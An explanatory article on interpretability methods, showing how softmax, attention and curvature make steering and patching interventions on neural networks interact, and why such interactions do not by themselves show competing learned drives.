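# How softmax, normalization and overlapping features make interventions on a neural network interact

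## Interventions, interactions and the inference to competing drives

A neural network turns an input, such as a text or a picture, into scores for a set of possible outputs through a long series of arithmetic steps. Researchers often study how a trained network arrives at its scores by making interventions, which are deliberate changes to something inside the network while it runs, and recording what happens to the output. Two interventions interact when their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Interactions are common, and ordinary parts of the architecture produce them even in networks that have no competing learned drives. An interaction alone therefore does not show that a network contains several such drives and weighs them against each other.

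### A forward pass and three ways to change it

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers, for each token position. This running vector is the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back. In the usual design a layer does this twice, first with its attention heads, which fetch information from other positions, and then with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately:

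z = x + head₁(x) + head₂(x) + …

x′ = z + MLP(z)

Here x is the stream that enters the layer and x′ is the stream that leaves it. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into logits, the unnormalized scores of the possible next tokens. The softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. The program then picks the most likely token or samples one from these probabilities. One run from input to output is called a forward pass.

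Since every component adds its output to the same vector, an experimenter can add something as well. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), a study of the direction along which a model's activations shift from one language to another, gives the recipe in its plainest form. Let h be the stream at some layer and d a direction of length one. Steering replaces h by h + c·d, where c sets the strength, and the added vector c·d is a steering vector. The same study also ablates the direction, which means that it removes whatever h carries along d beyond the average μ:

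h′ = h − ((h − μ)·d) d

Everything orthogonal to d stays the same. The remaining common intervention is replacement, or activation patching. The experimenter records part of the network's activity on one input and substitutes it during a run on another; the part may be a whole layer, an attention head or a single neuron, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues, 2026) calls addition parametric and replacement structural. The difference matters for interactions because an added term leaves the original activation in place, while a replacement discards it, along with anything earlier layers had put there.

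Steering vectors are often computed by subtracting one set of activations from another. In a 2023 post on the Alignment Forum, Alex Turner did this with a small network that moves a mouse through mazes. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) reports that the network was rewarded in training only for reaching a piece of cheese, which always lay somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. Turner ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, then subtracted the second set of activations from the first to get a "cheese vector" with 32,768 entries. Subtracting this vector about halfway through the forward pass often made the mouse move almost as if the cheese were absent. He computed a second vector from a pair of mazes that differed in how high up the reachable top-right square lay, and adding it often drew the mouse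 to the top-right corner. When he made both changes at once, he saw both effects and described them as "roughly additive".

### The interaction and its sign

To check a claim of that kind one needs an outcome measure Y, which is the number read off at the end: a probability, a logit, or a difference between two logits. One also needs four runs, with neither intervention, with A alone, with B alone and with both. The interaction is

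I = Y(AB) − Y(A) − Y(B) + Y(0).

Suppose Y is the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no", and the four runs give Y(0) = 1.0, Y(A) = 3.0, Y(B) = 2.5 and Y(AB) = 3.5. Alone, A raises Y by 2.0 and B raises it by 1.5. If the effects added, I would be zero and the two together would raise Y by 3.5. They raise it by only 2.5, so I = −1.0. Equivalently, A adds 1.0 when B is already present, which is 1.0 less than it adds alone.

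Throughout, an effect is the outcome with the intervention minus the outcome without it. Ablations usually lower the outcome, so their effects are usually negative. Let Y(0) = 5, Y(A) = 3, Y(B) = 4 and Y(AB) = 3. The joint loss is 2, smaller than the 3 predicted by adding the separate losses, and I = +1. Some papers count losses as positive effects, which would make I = −1 for the same four runs. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) does this for components patched together. The sign of I alone also doesn't show whether two interventions strengthen or weaken each other. I was negative in the "yes" and "no" example, where the interventions raised the outcome, and is positive in the ablation example, where they lower it, but in both cases the joint change is smaller than the sum of the separate changes.

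### Why curvature is needed

Let A add a fixed vector a, and let B add a fixed vector b, both to the same h at the same point in the network. Call everything downstream of that point, outcome measure included, F. Then

I = F(h + a + b) − F(h + a) − F(h + b) + F(h).

Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, derive from this an exact statement about curvature. Turn up the two additions with separate dials, s for a and r for b, each running from 0 to 1. The four runs are the corners of the parallelogram that the dials sweep out. The interaction is the effect of b at s = 1 minus its effect at s = 0. Each of those effects is a slope summed along one edge of the parallelogram, and the difference between the two slopes is in turn a rate of change summed across from one edge to the other. Two applications of the fundamental theorem of calculus therefore give

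I = ∫₀¹∫₀¹ aᵀ ∇²F(h + s·a + r·b) b ds dr = aᵀ M b.

∇²F is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how each slope of F changes from point to point. M is the average of that matrix over the parallelogram. The interaction is the change made by A, times the average curvature of the rest of the network, times the change made by B. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove the same identity and show that softmax and layer normalization are smooth enough for it to apply.

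An affine map, which is a matrix multiplication plus a constant, has zero second derivatives, so its interaction is zero however large a and b are. A curved F can also have zero interaction if it is the sum of one term that depends only on A and another that depends only on B. The interaction depends only on the mixed part of the curvature, which is how much moving along a changes the slope along b.

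An example with two activations shows how the interaction scales. Let F(h₁, h₂) = h₁ + h₂ + 0.5·h₁h₂, with both activations starting at zero. If A adds 2 to the first activation and B adds 2 to the second, each alone moves the outcome by 2 and both together move it by 6, so I = 2. Doubling both additions means that each alone moves the outcome by 4 and both together move it by 16, so I = 8. The interaction quadruples when the separate effects double. Strong steering can therefore produce large interactions between vectors whose effects nearly add at low strength. However, the quadrupling depends on constant curvature. In a real network, M changes as the parallelogram grows, and it can shrink once F enters a region of saturation, where the output barely responds to the input.

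If the map downstream of an intervention were affine, adding a vector and subtracting it would have equal and opposite effects. In the maze network Turner mainly studied, subtracting the cheese vector reduced cheese-seeking but adding it did not increase it, and adding the top-right vector worked but subtracting it did little. The downstream map was therefore plainly not affine. The effects of the two vectors could still be roughly additive, because the map can curve along each vector separately while the mixed term stays small.

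M generally cannot be determined from any single unit, because the curvature that makes two interventions interact may lie many layers away from both. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) compared the curvature of individual neurons' activation functions with the curvature of the whole network downstream, across three families of models. The network-level figure was 2 to 66 times larger, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). That study concerned the error in estimating the effect of one patch, where the same change enters the formula twice, but the same kind of Hessian appears in both cases.

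Tan and colleagues point out that the formula fails at the kink of a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, and for an outcome such as "which token came first". The four-run definition still works in both cases. A larger exception is interventions that do not add fixed vectors at one point. Suppose a network only doubles a number. If the number is 1, the output is 2. Intervention A adds 3 to the number, so the output becomes 8. Intervention B replaces the output with 0. Both together also give 0, so I = 0 − 8 − 0 + 2 = −6. The network has no curvature, and the interaction arises because B overwrites what A did upstream. The same happens when someone adds a vector along a direction at a layer and then ablates that direction there, because the projection deletes the addition.

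### From interaction to competing drives

Some AI safety researchers think that trained networks contain several drives. Shard theory, a research programme started by Quintin Pope and Turner, describes a trained agent as a collection of learned influences on its decisions, each active only in some situations. In work on language models, Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, assign each value, such as helpfulness or honesty, a loading on a shared set of internal directions, and infer a conflict between two values from the difference of their loadings. By steering along such directions, they shifted the judged trade-off the intended way for all eight pairs of values they tried in one model, Qwen2.5-7B.

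Much of the talk of competition comes from attempts to steer a model toward two things at once. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) reports that adding steering vectors together caused destructive interference in some studies and had mild success in others. In its own experiments, addition worked reliably once each vector had a suitable layer and strength. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) found that every method of applying two vectors together reduced the expression of the intended traits by at least 15%, and that one trait often dominated. It suggests that placing vectors at the same layer may let the model "balance competing effects". That phrase may mean only that the two vectors push the model in different directions, though readers can easily take it to mean more.

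The inference under examination can be set out in three steps:

1. Influences that are independent of each other have effects that add.
2. The effects of these two interventions do not add.
3. So something in the network takes in both influences and weighs them against each other.

Whether the first premise is true depends on the outcome measure. Two effects that add on one scale will generally not add if the experimenter reports the square of the outcome instead, even though nothing inside the network has changed.

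The second premise has to be measured, and a disappointing result with two vectors does not establish it. *ORBIT* (2026) traces problems with summed vectors to their geometry. Longer vectors dominate the sum, and some pairs point partly in opposite directions, others partly in the same direction. The cosine between "concise" and "expert" was −0.45 at one layer, and between "casual" and "empathetic" it was +0.46. Opposed vectors partly cancel when added, but this does not by itself show an interaction. If the "concise" vector on its own makes answers less expert, then a loss of expertise under both vectors may be exactly the sum of the two effects, with I equal to zero. Measuring I requires four runs: one with neither vector, one with each alone, and one with both.

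The last step fails outright. If the outcome measure is fixed and the interaction is real, the two influences do meet somewhere, but they need not be weighed against each other, because any shared nonlinearity can make them interact. For example, suppose a network only scores how likely a picture is to show a cat. Ears add 3 to the score, whiskers add 3, and the score cannot rise above 4. The score is 0 with neither feature, 3 with either one alone, and 4 with both, so I = 4 − 3 − 3 + 0 = −2. The two signals support the same conclusion, so there is no conflict to resolve. Yet someone who saw only the four scores could not distinguish this network from one in which two drives share a limited amount of control.

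Interventions also interact within a single task in real networks. Ernst and colleagues studied Llama 3.2 (3B) translating English words into French. They drew pairs of neurons from the sixteen with the largest expected effect and varied the strength of both interventions in each pair. The effects on the logit of the correct token interacted, even though the neurons in each pair were in different layers and the task involved no competing goal.

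Competing drives also need not produce an interaction. A difference of two loadings, like the one Che and Wu read off, is an affine function of the loadings, so it produces no interaction by itself. If one drive only raised a logit and another only lowered it, their effects would add exactly. Turner took the additive combination of his vectors as a sign that the network's goals can be mixed and matched. If additive and non-additive effects can both be taken as evidence of separate motivations, the value of I alone cannot be the test.

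### Three explanations for an interaction

An interaction is mechanical if a general operation of the architecture would produce it for any two signals of the same sizes and angles, whatever they represent. Examples are the cap on the cat score and a softmax that turns two additive changes to a logit into non-additive changes to a probability.

Training can also produce an interaction that serves a single task. It may lead a component to contribute more when another component's signal is missing, or to suppress an answer that other components have promoted too strongly. The interaction then depends on what the signals represent, so two arbitrary signals of the same size would not reproduce it, but all the components still serve one kind of outcome.

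Arbitration is a learned computation that takes in the strengths of two drives and sets how far each governs the action. A drive is a learned internal state that an experimenter can manipulate separately and that pushes behaviour toward one kind of outcome across situations. Turner uses a weaker standard for a network "wanting" X, which is that something "contextually influences the policy to steer towards X". His top-right vector meets that standard. It is less clear whether the vector acts on a drive, since it came from mazes that differed in where a path led, and adding it may change what the network represents about the maze rather than how strongly anything pushes it toward the corner.

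By contrast, a network has a single objective when everything it has learned pushes toward one kind of outcome. This definition applies to the trained network, not the training signal. The maze network was trained with one reward, but its behaviour suggested to the people who studied it that it had learned two goals, the cheese and the corner.

The three explanations are compatible. A network that arbitrated between drives would have to do so with the operations it has, and a softmax over two competing scores is an obvious candidate. Finding that an interaction passes through a softmax therefore does not rule out arbitration.

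## Interactions created by the output softmax

The softmax at the end of a language model makes interventions interact even when every operation before it adds their effects exactly. If the possible next tokens have logits z₁, z₂, and so on, it gives token i the probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / S, where S = exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …

Adding a fixed amount to one logit multiplies that token's numerator by a fixed factor. However, S grows too, so the gain in probability depends on all the other logits. (Attention heads use the same function inside the network, to divide their attention among tokens.)

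### Two options

With two options, the probabilities depend only on the logit difference Δ = z₁ − z₂, because p₁ = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ)). This function is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is steep around a probability of 0.5 and nearly flat close to 0 and 1.

If interventions A and B each add 2 to Δ, their effects on Δ always add, but their interaction I on the probability of option one depends on where Δ starts. If Δ starts at 0, the probability is 0.50 with neither intervention, 0.88 with either one and 0.98 with both, so I = 0.98 − 0.88 − 0.88 + 0.50 = −0.28. If Δ starts at −4, the probabilities are 0.02, 0.12 and 0.50, and I = +0.28. If it starts at −2, they are 0.12, 0.50 and 0.88, and I is zero. Someone who saw only the first case would probably call A and B redundant, since either one alone produces most of the combined increase in probability, while the second case looks like synergy.

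Statisticians have long dealt with this problem. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) notes that a logit model without an interaction term can still have an interaction on the probability. *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024) defines "no interaction" separately for differences in probability, log-probability and log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)). In *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model*, Gotthardt and Steglich (2026) model how people choose friends, using probabilities with exactly the softmax form. They call an interaction on probability "mechanical" if it comes only from the softmax's nonlinearity, and "conceptual" if the underlying score contains an interaction term. In friendship data from Glasgow, they found that reciprocity and shared friends reinforce each other when people form ties but partly substitute for each other when people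 keep them. A higher starting probability can produce such a reversal by itself, as the two-option example shows.

### Three options and the shared denominator

With a third option, two interventions can interact even though they act on different logits. Suppose all three logits start at 0, A adds 2 to the logit for option one, and B adds 2 to the logit for option two.

| Outcome measure | Neither | A | B | Both | I |
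|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of option one | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.47 | −0.09 |
| Log-probability of option one | −1.10 | −0.24 | −2.24 | −0.76 | +0.62 |
| Probability of option one minus probability of option three | 0 | 0.68 | 0 | 0.40 | −0.28 |
| Logit of option one minus logit of option three | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

B lowers the probability of option one from 0.33 to 0.11 only by increasing the softmax denominator, S. It doesn't change option one's logit, so it would be misleading to say that B suppresses option one.

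The shared sum S also explains the other rows. The log-probability of option one is z₁ − log S. The two interventions' effects on z₁ add, so the whole interaction comes from log S. Since log S is the same for every option, all three options have the same interaction of +0.62 on log-probability. Subtracting one option's log-probability from another's cancels log S, so the log-ratio of their probabilities equals their logit difference, which has no interaction.

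The mixed second derivative gives the sign of the interaction on probability. Differentiating p₁ = exp(z₁)/S once gives

∂p₁/∂z₁ = p₁(1 − p₁) and ∂p₁/∂z₂ = −p₁p₂.

The first of these is p₁ − p₁². Its derivative with respect to z₂ is (1 − 2p₁) times ∂p₁/∂z₂, so

∂²p₁/∂z₁∂z₂ = −p₁p₂(1 − 2p₁).

This derivative is negative while option one has less than half the probability and positive once it has more. At the start of the example it equals −1/27. Multiplying it by the two logit changes, each of 2, predicts an interaction of about −0.15. The actual interaction is −0.09, because A pushes p₁ past one half, where the derivative is positive and cancels part of the total. If both interventions act on the same logit, the second derivative is p₁(1 − p₁)(1 − 2p₁), which is positive below one half and negative above, so the interaction in the two-option example changed sign.

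### Probability, log-probability or logit difference

Of these measures, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference most for activation patching, because the residual stream is a sum and each term adds its own amount to the logit difference, ignoring the final layer normalization. They imagine a component that always subtracts 1 from the logit of any name that has already appeared twice. Its effect on the logit difference between two names is always 1, but its effect on probability depends on what else the network is doing. They note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

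Log-probability behaves much like a logit while the answer is unlikely, but it saturates once the answer is the top guess. *Forbidden Facts* (2023), an investigation of competing objectives in Llama-2, gives the example of a token that goes from 99% to 99.9999%. If the other logits stay fixed, the token's logit has to rise by 9.22, but its probability rises by less than one percentage point and its log-probability by only 0.01. A second intervention that pushed the same way would appear to do nothing on either measure.

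The choice between probability and logit difference also changes conclusions about real networks. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) patched the MLP outputs of GPT-2 XL in a test of factual recall and used a ratio to measure how strongly the effects concentrated on the last token of the subject. The ratio was 4.33 with probability and 1.22 with logit difference.

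Logit differences also have weaknesses. The difference can grow because the right answer's logit rose or because the wrong answer's logit fell. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch that only damages the model may count as an improvement, because it lowers a confident wrong answer. They suggest checking each answer separately as well. A logit difference also doesn't show whether either answer is likely. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) therefore describes probabilities as useful for separating a change specific to the answer tokens from one that affects the whole vocabulary, and logits as useful for revealing components that demote an answer whose probability is already near zero. *Beyond Patching* (2026) reports a difference of probabilities in addition to the logit difference on tasks where unnormalized logits can mislead, for example because neighbouring tokens absorb much of the probability.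 This is a sensible supplement, but a difference of probabilities does not remove the interaction, as the third row of the table shows.

Log-odds reliably avoid interactions created by the softmax only when there are two options. Suppose there are three options, with all logits again starting at zero. A adds 2 to the logit of option two, and B adds 2 to the logit of option three. The log-odds of option one against the other two together then have an interaction of +0.87, because the probabilities of the other two are summed before taking the logarithm. The same problem arises whenever several tokens count as correct, as in the tasks in *Beyond Patching* where the answer can be any number above a given one.

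An interaction measured on probability is still real. If two steering vectors together make a harmful answer far more likely than either does alone, that matters to whoever deploys the model. But the logit difference between two specific tokens is a better starting point for finding out whether the two influences interact within the network, before the output softmax.

### How probabilities change as steering gets stronger

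Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out how the softmax shapes the effect of a single steering vector as its strength α grows. Their theoretical model reduces a transformer to two parts: a freely trainable vector h for each context in the training data, and a matrix W that turns h into logits. The vocabulary is divided into separate groups of tokens, one per concept, and a token is more likely after a context from its own group. The trained model reproduces the probabilities in the data perfectly. The steering vector v is the average h over a set of contexts with the target concept, minus the average over a set without it.

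The steered logits are W(h + αv), which is affine in α, so all the curvature comes from the softmax. Because training is perfect, steering adds αM(z) to the logit of token z, up to a constant that all tokens share. M(z) is the average log-probability of z after contexts with the concept, minus its average after contexts without it. Steering therefore multiplies each token's probability by exp(αM(z)), and the softmax rescales the results to sum to one. A token's probability rises as long as its M is above the average M, weighted by the current probabilities. That average rises with α, so eventually only the tokens with the highest M keep gaining probability.

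Most tokens therefore follow a pattern called a "bump", in which their probability rises to a peak and then falls. Suppose three tokens start with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and have M values of 0, 2 and 3. The second token then has a probability of 0.38 at α = 1, 0.50 at α = 2 and 0.31 at α = 3. If A adds the steering vector with strength 2 and B adds the same vector with strength 1, B raises the second token's probability from 0.09 to 0.38 on its own but lowers it from 0.50 to 0.31 when A is already present, so I = −0.48. B's effect on the probability changes sign even though both interventions push along the same direction and their effects on the logits add exactly.

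The theory also predicts that the probabilities of the target concept's tokens peak at higher strengths than those of other tokens, and that the probabilities of tokens with the highest M never stop rising. The target concept's total probability should grow along an S-shaped curve. If a concept contains none of the tokens with the highest or lowest M, its probability should approach zero at extreme strengths in either direction. For α near zero, the loss on ordinary text should grow with the square of α.

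Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven language models: a one-layer GPT they trained, three sizes of GPT-2, two of Gemma 3 (1B and 4B), three of Qwen 3 (0.6B, 4B and 8B), Llama 2 (7B) and Mistral (7B). They steered toward twelve concepts, including joy, evil and coding. The bump and the U-shaped loss around zero appeared across the models. At very large strengths the loss levelled off, which they attribute to normalization, which the simplified model leaves out.

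The evidence on concepts is weaker. At each strength, another model, Gemma 3 12B, judged whether the concept was present in 32 sampled completions to each of 12 prompts. The curves were mostly S-shaped, but less reliably so for early layers and for harder concepts such as lying. One curve for "evil" had an early spike, largely because the judge counted words like "cold" and "sad" as evil. Stricter instructions removed much of the spike. These experiments also varied one vector at a time, so they support the predicted curves but don't directly measure an interaction between two vectors.

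Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, did combine two different influences. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether various statements were something it would say, and recorded the probability of the answer that fitted a persona such as a psychopath. They varied both the strength m of a steering vector and the number N of example answers in the prompt, up to 128. Their formula is

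log-odds of the persona's answer = a·m + b + g·Nᵏ,

with a, b, g and k fitted to the data. It has no interaction term. Even so, its predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit correlated with the model's probabilities at r = 0.98, averaged over five personas. On the probability scale, the same sum produces abrupt switches. A few more examples can leave the answer almost unchanged at one steering strength and reverse it at another.

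This is good evidence that the two influences roughly add on log-odds, but it doesn't measure I directly. The correlation could be this high even with a modest interaction, because much of the variation comes from the S-shape. The paper explains the result by proposing that both interventions update a single belief about the persona, which requires no competition between drives.

### What a logit difference leaves in place

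A logit difference removes the output softmax's denominator, but the network upstream of the logits is still nonlinear. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B and measured the log-ratio of the probabilities of two opposite answers to the same prompt. The log-ratio grew almost linearly at small steering strengths, then bent and flattened. Two interventions that are each strong enough to leave the linear range will not add, even when measured by log-ratio.

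The paper suggests that strong steering pushes activations away from the region that later layers were trained to read. Its formula fits the curves closely, mostly with R² above 0.95. But the formula has separate decay parameters for positive and negative strengths, so the fit is better evidence for the shape of the curve than for the explanation. When answers are longer than one token, some of the bend may also come from the softmax denominators. Once the two answers diverge, their later tokens have different contexts, so the denominators differ and no longer cancel.

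Outcomes that depend on many choices are even harder to analyze. Suppose that a mouse reaches its goal only if it makes ten correct moves in a row, each an independent choice between two options with Δ = 0, and that A and B each add 2 to Δ at every move. The chance of reaching the goal is 0.001 with neither, 0.28 with either one alone and 0.83 with both, so I = +0.27, compared with −0.28 for a single move. Using the log-odds of reaching the goal doesn't remove the interaction, which is then −3.4. Fitting a single curve from an additive score to the outcome could account for the interaction here, but only because both interventions act through the same score.

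In generated text, each sampled token also becomes part of the context for the next. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) describes a method that adds a bias to the logits, so no later layers can alter its effect within a step. Even so, the judged accuracy of whole texts from Llama 3.1 8B rose from 64.67% at a bias of 1.0 to 84.53% at 1.5, then fell at 2.0 and 2.5. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that judged trait expression also rose and then fell as activation steering got stronger, while the coherence of the answers dropped steadily.

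A scoring formula can add an interaction after the model has generated the text. One benchmark that Xu and colleagues used takes the harmonic mean of three scores from 0 to 2, for concept, instruction and fluency. Suppose fluency is 2 and the other two scores are 1. Intervention A raises the concept score to 2, and B raises the instruction score to 2. The combined score is 1.2 with neither, 1.5 with either one alone and 2.0 with both, so I = +0.2 even though each intervention changes only one of the three scores.

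*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* found that trait expression dropped with two vectors, but this result also depends on a judge's scores, and many of the outputs were somewhat incoherent. Incoherent text can score lower on both traits even if no computation in the network trades off one against the other.

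## Interactions created by attention

Taking a logit difference cancels the denominator of the output softmax, but not the denominator of the softmax in each attention head. Each head also multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values. Two interventions can therefore interact inside a single head even if everything after that head is affine.

### How an attention head works

A head produces one output vector for each token position. To produce the one for position t, it uses the residual stream at t and at all earlier positions. Let uᵢ be the stream at position i after normalization. Three learned matrices turn these vectors into a query at position t, and into a key and a value at every position i up to t:

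q = W_Q uₜ, kᵢ = W_K uᵢ, vᵢ = W_V uᵢ

The head then computes a score for each position, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and adds up the values in proportion to their weights:

sᵢ = q·kᵢ / √d

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₜ))

o = w₁v₁ + … + wₜvₜ

Here d is the number of entries in q. Another matrix maps o to a vector the size of the residual stream, and the network adds this vector to the stream.

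A token's score is high when its key points in roughly the same direction as the query. Queries and keys therefore determine which tokens the head copies information from, and values determine what information it copies. After the prompt "City: Barcelona, Country:", for example, a head might put most of its weight on "Barcelona" and copy information that raises the logit of "Spain".

If the weights never changed, o would be a linear function of the values, and the effects of interventions on different values would add. For this reason, researchers sometimes freeze the attention pattern by holding the weights at recorded values. In an ordinary run, interventions also change the weights.

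### Where a head multiplies activations

Ernst and colleagues use a toy network to show how multiplication makes two interventions interact. The network sends a number x along two paths and multiplies the results, so its output is x². Intervention A adds δ₁ to x before the paths split, and B adds δ₂ on one path only. Alone, A changes the output by 2xδ₁ + δ₁² and B changes it by xδ₂. Together they change it by the sum of these amounts plus a cross term, δ₁δ₂. With x = 3, δ₁ = 2 and δ₂ = 1, the output is 9 with neither, 25 with A, 12 with B and 30 with both, so I = 2. Estimates based on the slopes at the starting point miss the cross term, but an estimate for A includes it if the slope is taken with B already in place. Ernst and colleagues name self-attention as a part of the transformer that contains such products.

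The attention score is one source of interaction between two interventions, A and B. If A adds a vector a to the query q and B adds a vector b to one token's key k, the score becomes (q + a)·(k + b)/√d, and the interaction on the score is a·b/√d. This is zero if a and b are orthogonal, even if each intervention changes the score a lot by itself.

Steering can avoid this interaction. Experimenters often add a steering vector at every position, which shifts the query and gives every key the same shift. Leaving normalization aside, two such vectors add the same cross term to every token's score, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax's output. In most current models the cross term cancels only partly, because these models rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so the cross term varies with the distance between tokens. It doesn't cancel at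 all when the interventions act at different positions, for example one on a name early in the text and the other on the last token.

The other product in attention is between weights and values. Suppose a head reads two tokens, both with score 0, and the outcome is its output along one direction, on which the first token's value is 1 and the second's is 0. A adds 2.2 to the first token's score, which raises its weight from 0.5 to 0.9. B raises that token's value from 1 to 3. The output is 0.5 with neither, 0.9 with A, 1.5 with B and 2.7 with both, so I = +0.8, the change in weight times the change in value. A scales B's effect on the output, but this would be true of any two signals if one changed a token's score and the other changed its value, so it isn't evidence that the network learned to let one control the other.

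### Competition for a fixed total weight

A head's attention weights always sum to one, so raising one token's score lowers the weights of all the others. As with the output softmax, ∂wᵢ/∂sⱼ = −wᵢwⱼ for two different tokens i and j. If an experimenter removes a token with weight w and the other scores stay the same, every other weight grows by a factor of 1/(1 − w).

*VisiPruner* (2025) studied models that process images together with text. Some image tokens were attention sinks, which draw a lot of attention weight although their value vectors are short. In one example, the image sinks held 0.053 of the weight, and removing them raised the weight on similar sinks in the text by 0.051. Almost all of the freed weight therefore went to tokens that had nothing to do with the image. However, the experiment removed the image tokens before the first layer, so later attention scores may have changed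 as well.

Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, studied the opposite change, in which the number of competing tokens grows. They gave models questions that depended on one supporting fact and surrounded that fact with up to about 4,000 tokens of unrelated text. As the background grew, the fact's tokens received less total weight and ranked lower by weight. In all four models they tested this way, the average loss on the answer was higher in the longest condition than in the shortest. A larger softmax denominator would produce a change in this direction, but the experiment doesn't isolate that effect because background text can also alter the queries and keys.

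### Two copies of one answer

Competition for attention weight can make two tokens look like a main mechanism and its backup. Suppose a head reads twelve tokens. Two carry the same answer and have a score of 5, and the other ten are irrelevant and have a score of 0. The outcome is the total weight on the two answer tokens. This equals the head's output along the answer direction if the answer tokens each have a value of 1 in that direction and the others have 0. Intervention A lowers the first answer token's score to 0, and B does the same to the second. The table compares lowering a token's score with setting its weight to zero after the softmax.

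| Intervention | Answer's weight, scores lowered | Answer's weight, weights set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.967 | 0.967 |
| A | 0.937 | 0.484 |
| B | 0.937 | 0.484 |
| Both | 0.167 | 0 |
| I | −0.74 | 0 |

When the experimenter lowers scores, each intervention alone reduces the weight on the answer by only 0.03, but both together reduce it by 0.80. After A, the second token's weight rises from 0.48 to 0.93 because the softmax reassigns weight from the first token. The second token's score stays at 5, and nothing in the head detects that the first token is missing. Some networks do learn components that take over when another one fails, but this head has learned no backup.

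Switching to log-odds does not remove the interaction here, for the same reason as when several output tokens count as correct. The interaction measured on the log-odds of the answer's total weight is −3.6.

The last column has no interaction because zeroing a weight after the softmax does not change the other weights. Mudarisov and colleagues tested the effect of rescaling the remaining weights in real models. They kept only the N tokens with the highest weights in every head and looked for the smallest N that preserved a model's performance. Rescaling the remaining weights to sum to one could substantially reduce this N. Two experimenters who both report "removing a token from attention" may therefore find different interactions in the same head if only one of them rescales the weights.

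*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) calls the same effect self-repair in attention and compares it to Judea Pearl's example of a firing squad. If two soldiers shoot a prisoner, he would have died even if one of them had held fire, so testing one soldier at a time suggests that neither shot mattered. This is an OR-gate, whose output is on if at least one input is on. The comparison holds only when the tokens contribute nearly the same thing to the head's output. If the two high-scoring tokens carried different answers, lowering one score would visibly shift the output toward the other answer.

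The OR-gate also makes gradients misleading, since they measure the effect of a very small change. In the twelve-token example, the slope of the answer's total weight W with respect to the first token's score is w₁(1 − W) = 0.484 × 0.033 = 0.016. Based on this slope, lowering both scores by 5 should reduce W by about 0.16, a fifth of the actual reduction. The proposed remedy is to recompute the softmax at a higher temperature during the backward pass, dividing all scores by some T above 1 to make the weights more even. With T = 5, the same expression w₁(1 − W) is 0.114, about seven times as large. The modified gradient is useful for finding tokens that may matter jointly, but it depends on the chosen T and comes from a softmax that the network never ran, so it can't replace the four runs that measure I.

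### Saturation at both ends

A token's attention weight w is a sigmoid function of its score when the other scores are fixed, as in an output softmax with two options, because the other scores affect w only through the sum of their exponentials. Raising the score raises the log-odds of w by the same amount, but the slope of w with respect to the score is w(1 − w), which is close to zero when w is near 0 or 1.

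If a token has an attention weight of 0.001, adding 1 to its score raises the weight to 0.003, and adding 2 raises it to 0.007. Adding 10 raises it to 0.957, although the slope at the starting point predicts a gain of only 0.01. A token with starting weight w reaches a weight of one half when its log-odds reach zero, which requires its score to rise by log((1 − w)/w). For small w this is about log(1/w), which is 6.9 for a weight of 0.001 and 13.8 for a weight of one in a million. Conversely, a token with a weight of 0.999 stays above one half until its score has fallen by 6.9.

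Two interventions on the same score therefore interact as they do in the two-option case, and the sign of the interaction depends on the starting weight. If A and B each add 5 to the score of the token whose weight starts at 0.001, its weight becomes 0.129 with either intervention alone and 0.957 with both, so I = +0.70.

### Why gradients missed important queries and keys

Saturation became a practical problem when researchers tried to reduce the computation required for activation patching. Patching needs a separate forward pass for every component, and Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching instead estimates each component's effect by multiplying the change in its activation by the slope of the outcome with respect to that activation. This requires only two forward passes and one backward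 pass to cover every component.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, showed that this shortcut overlooks important queries and keys. If a head's weight on a token is saturated on the original prompt, its slope is nearly zero, so the estimate is nearly zero as well. Yet the query or key from the other prompt may move the score far enough to leave the flat region. Their correction recomputes the attention softmax exactly with the patched query or key, and uses the slope only for what comes after:

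estimated effect = sum over tokens of (change in attention weight × slope of the outcome with respect to that weight)

Doing this for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two additional forward passes, partly because of the softmax properties described above. Patching a key changes only one score for a given query, so the token's new weight can be calculated from the shift in log-odds, and the other weights keep their proportions to one another.

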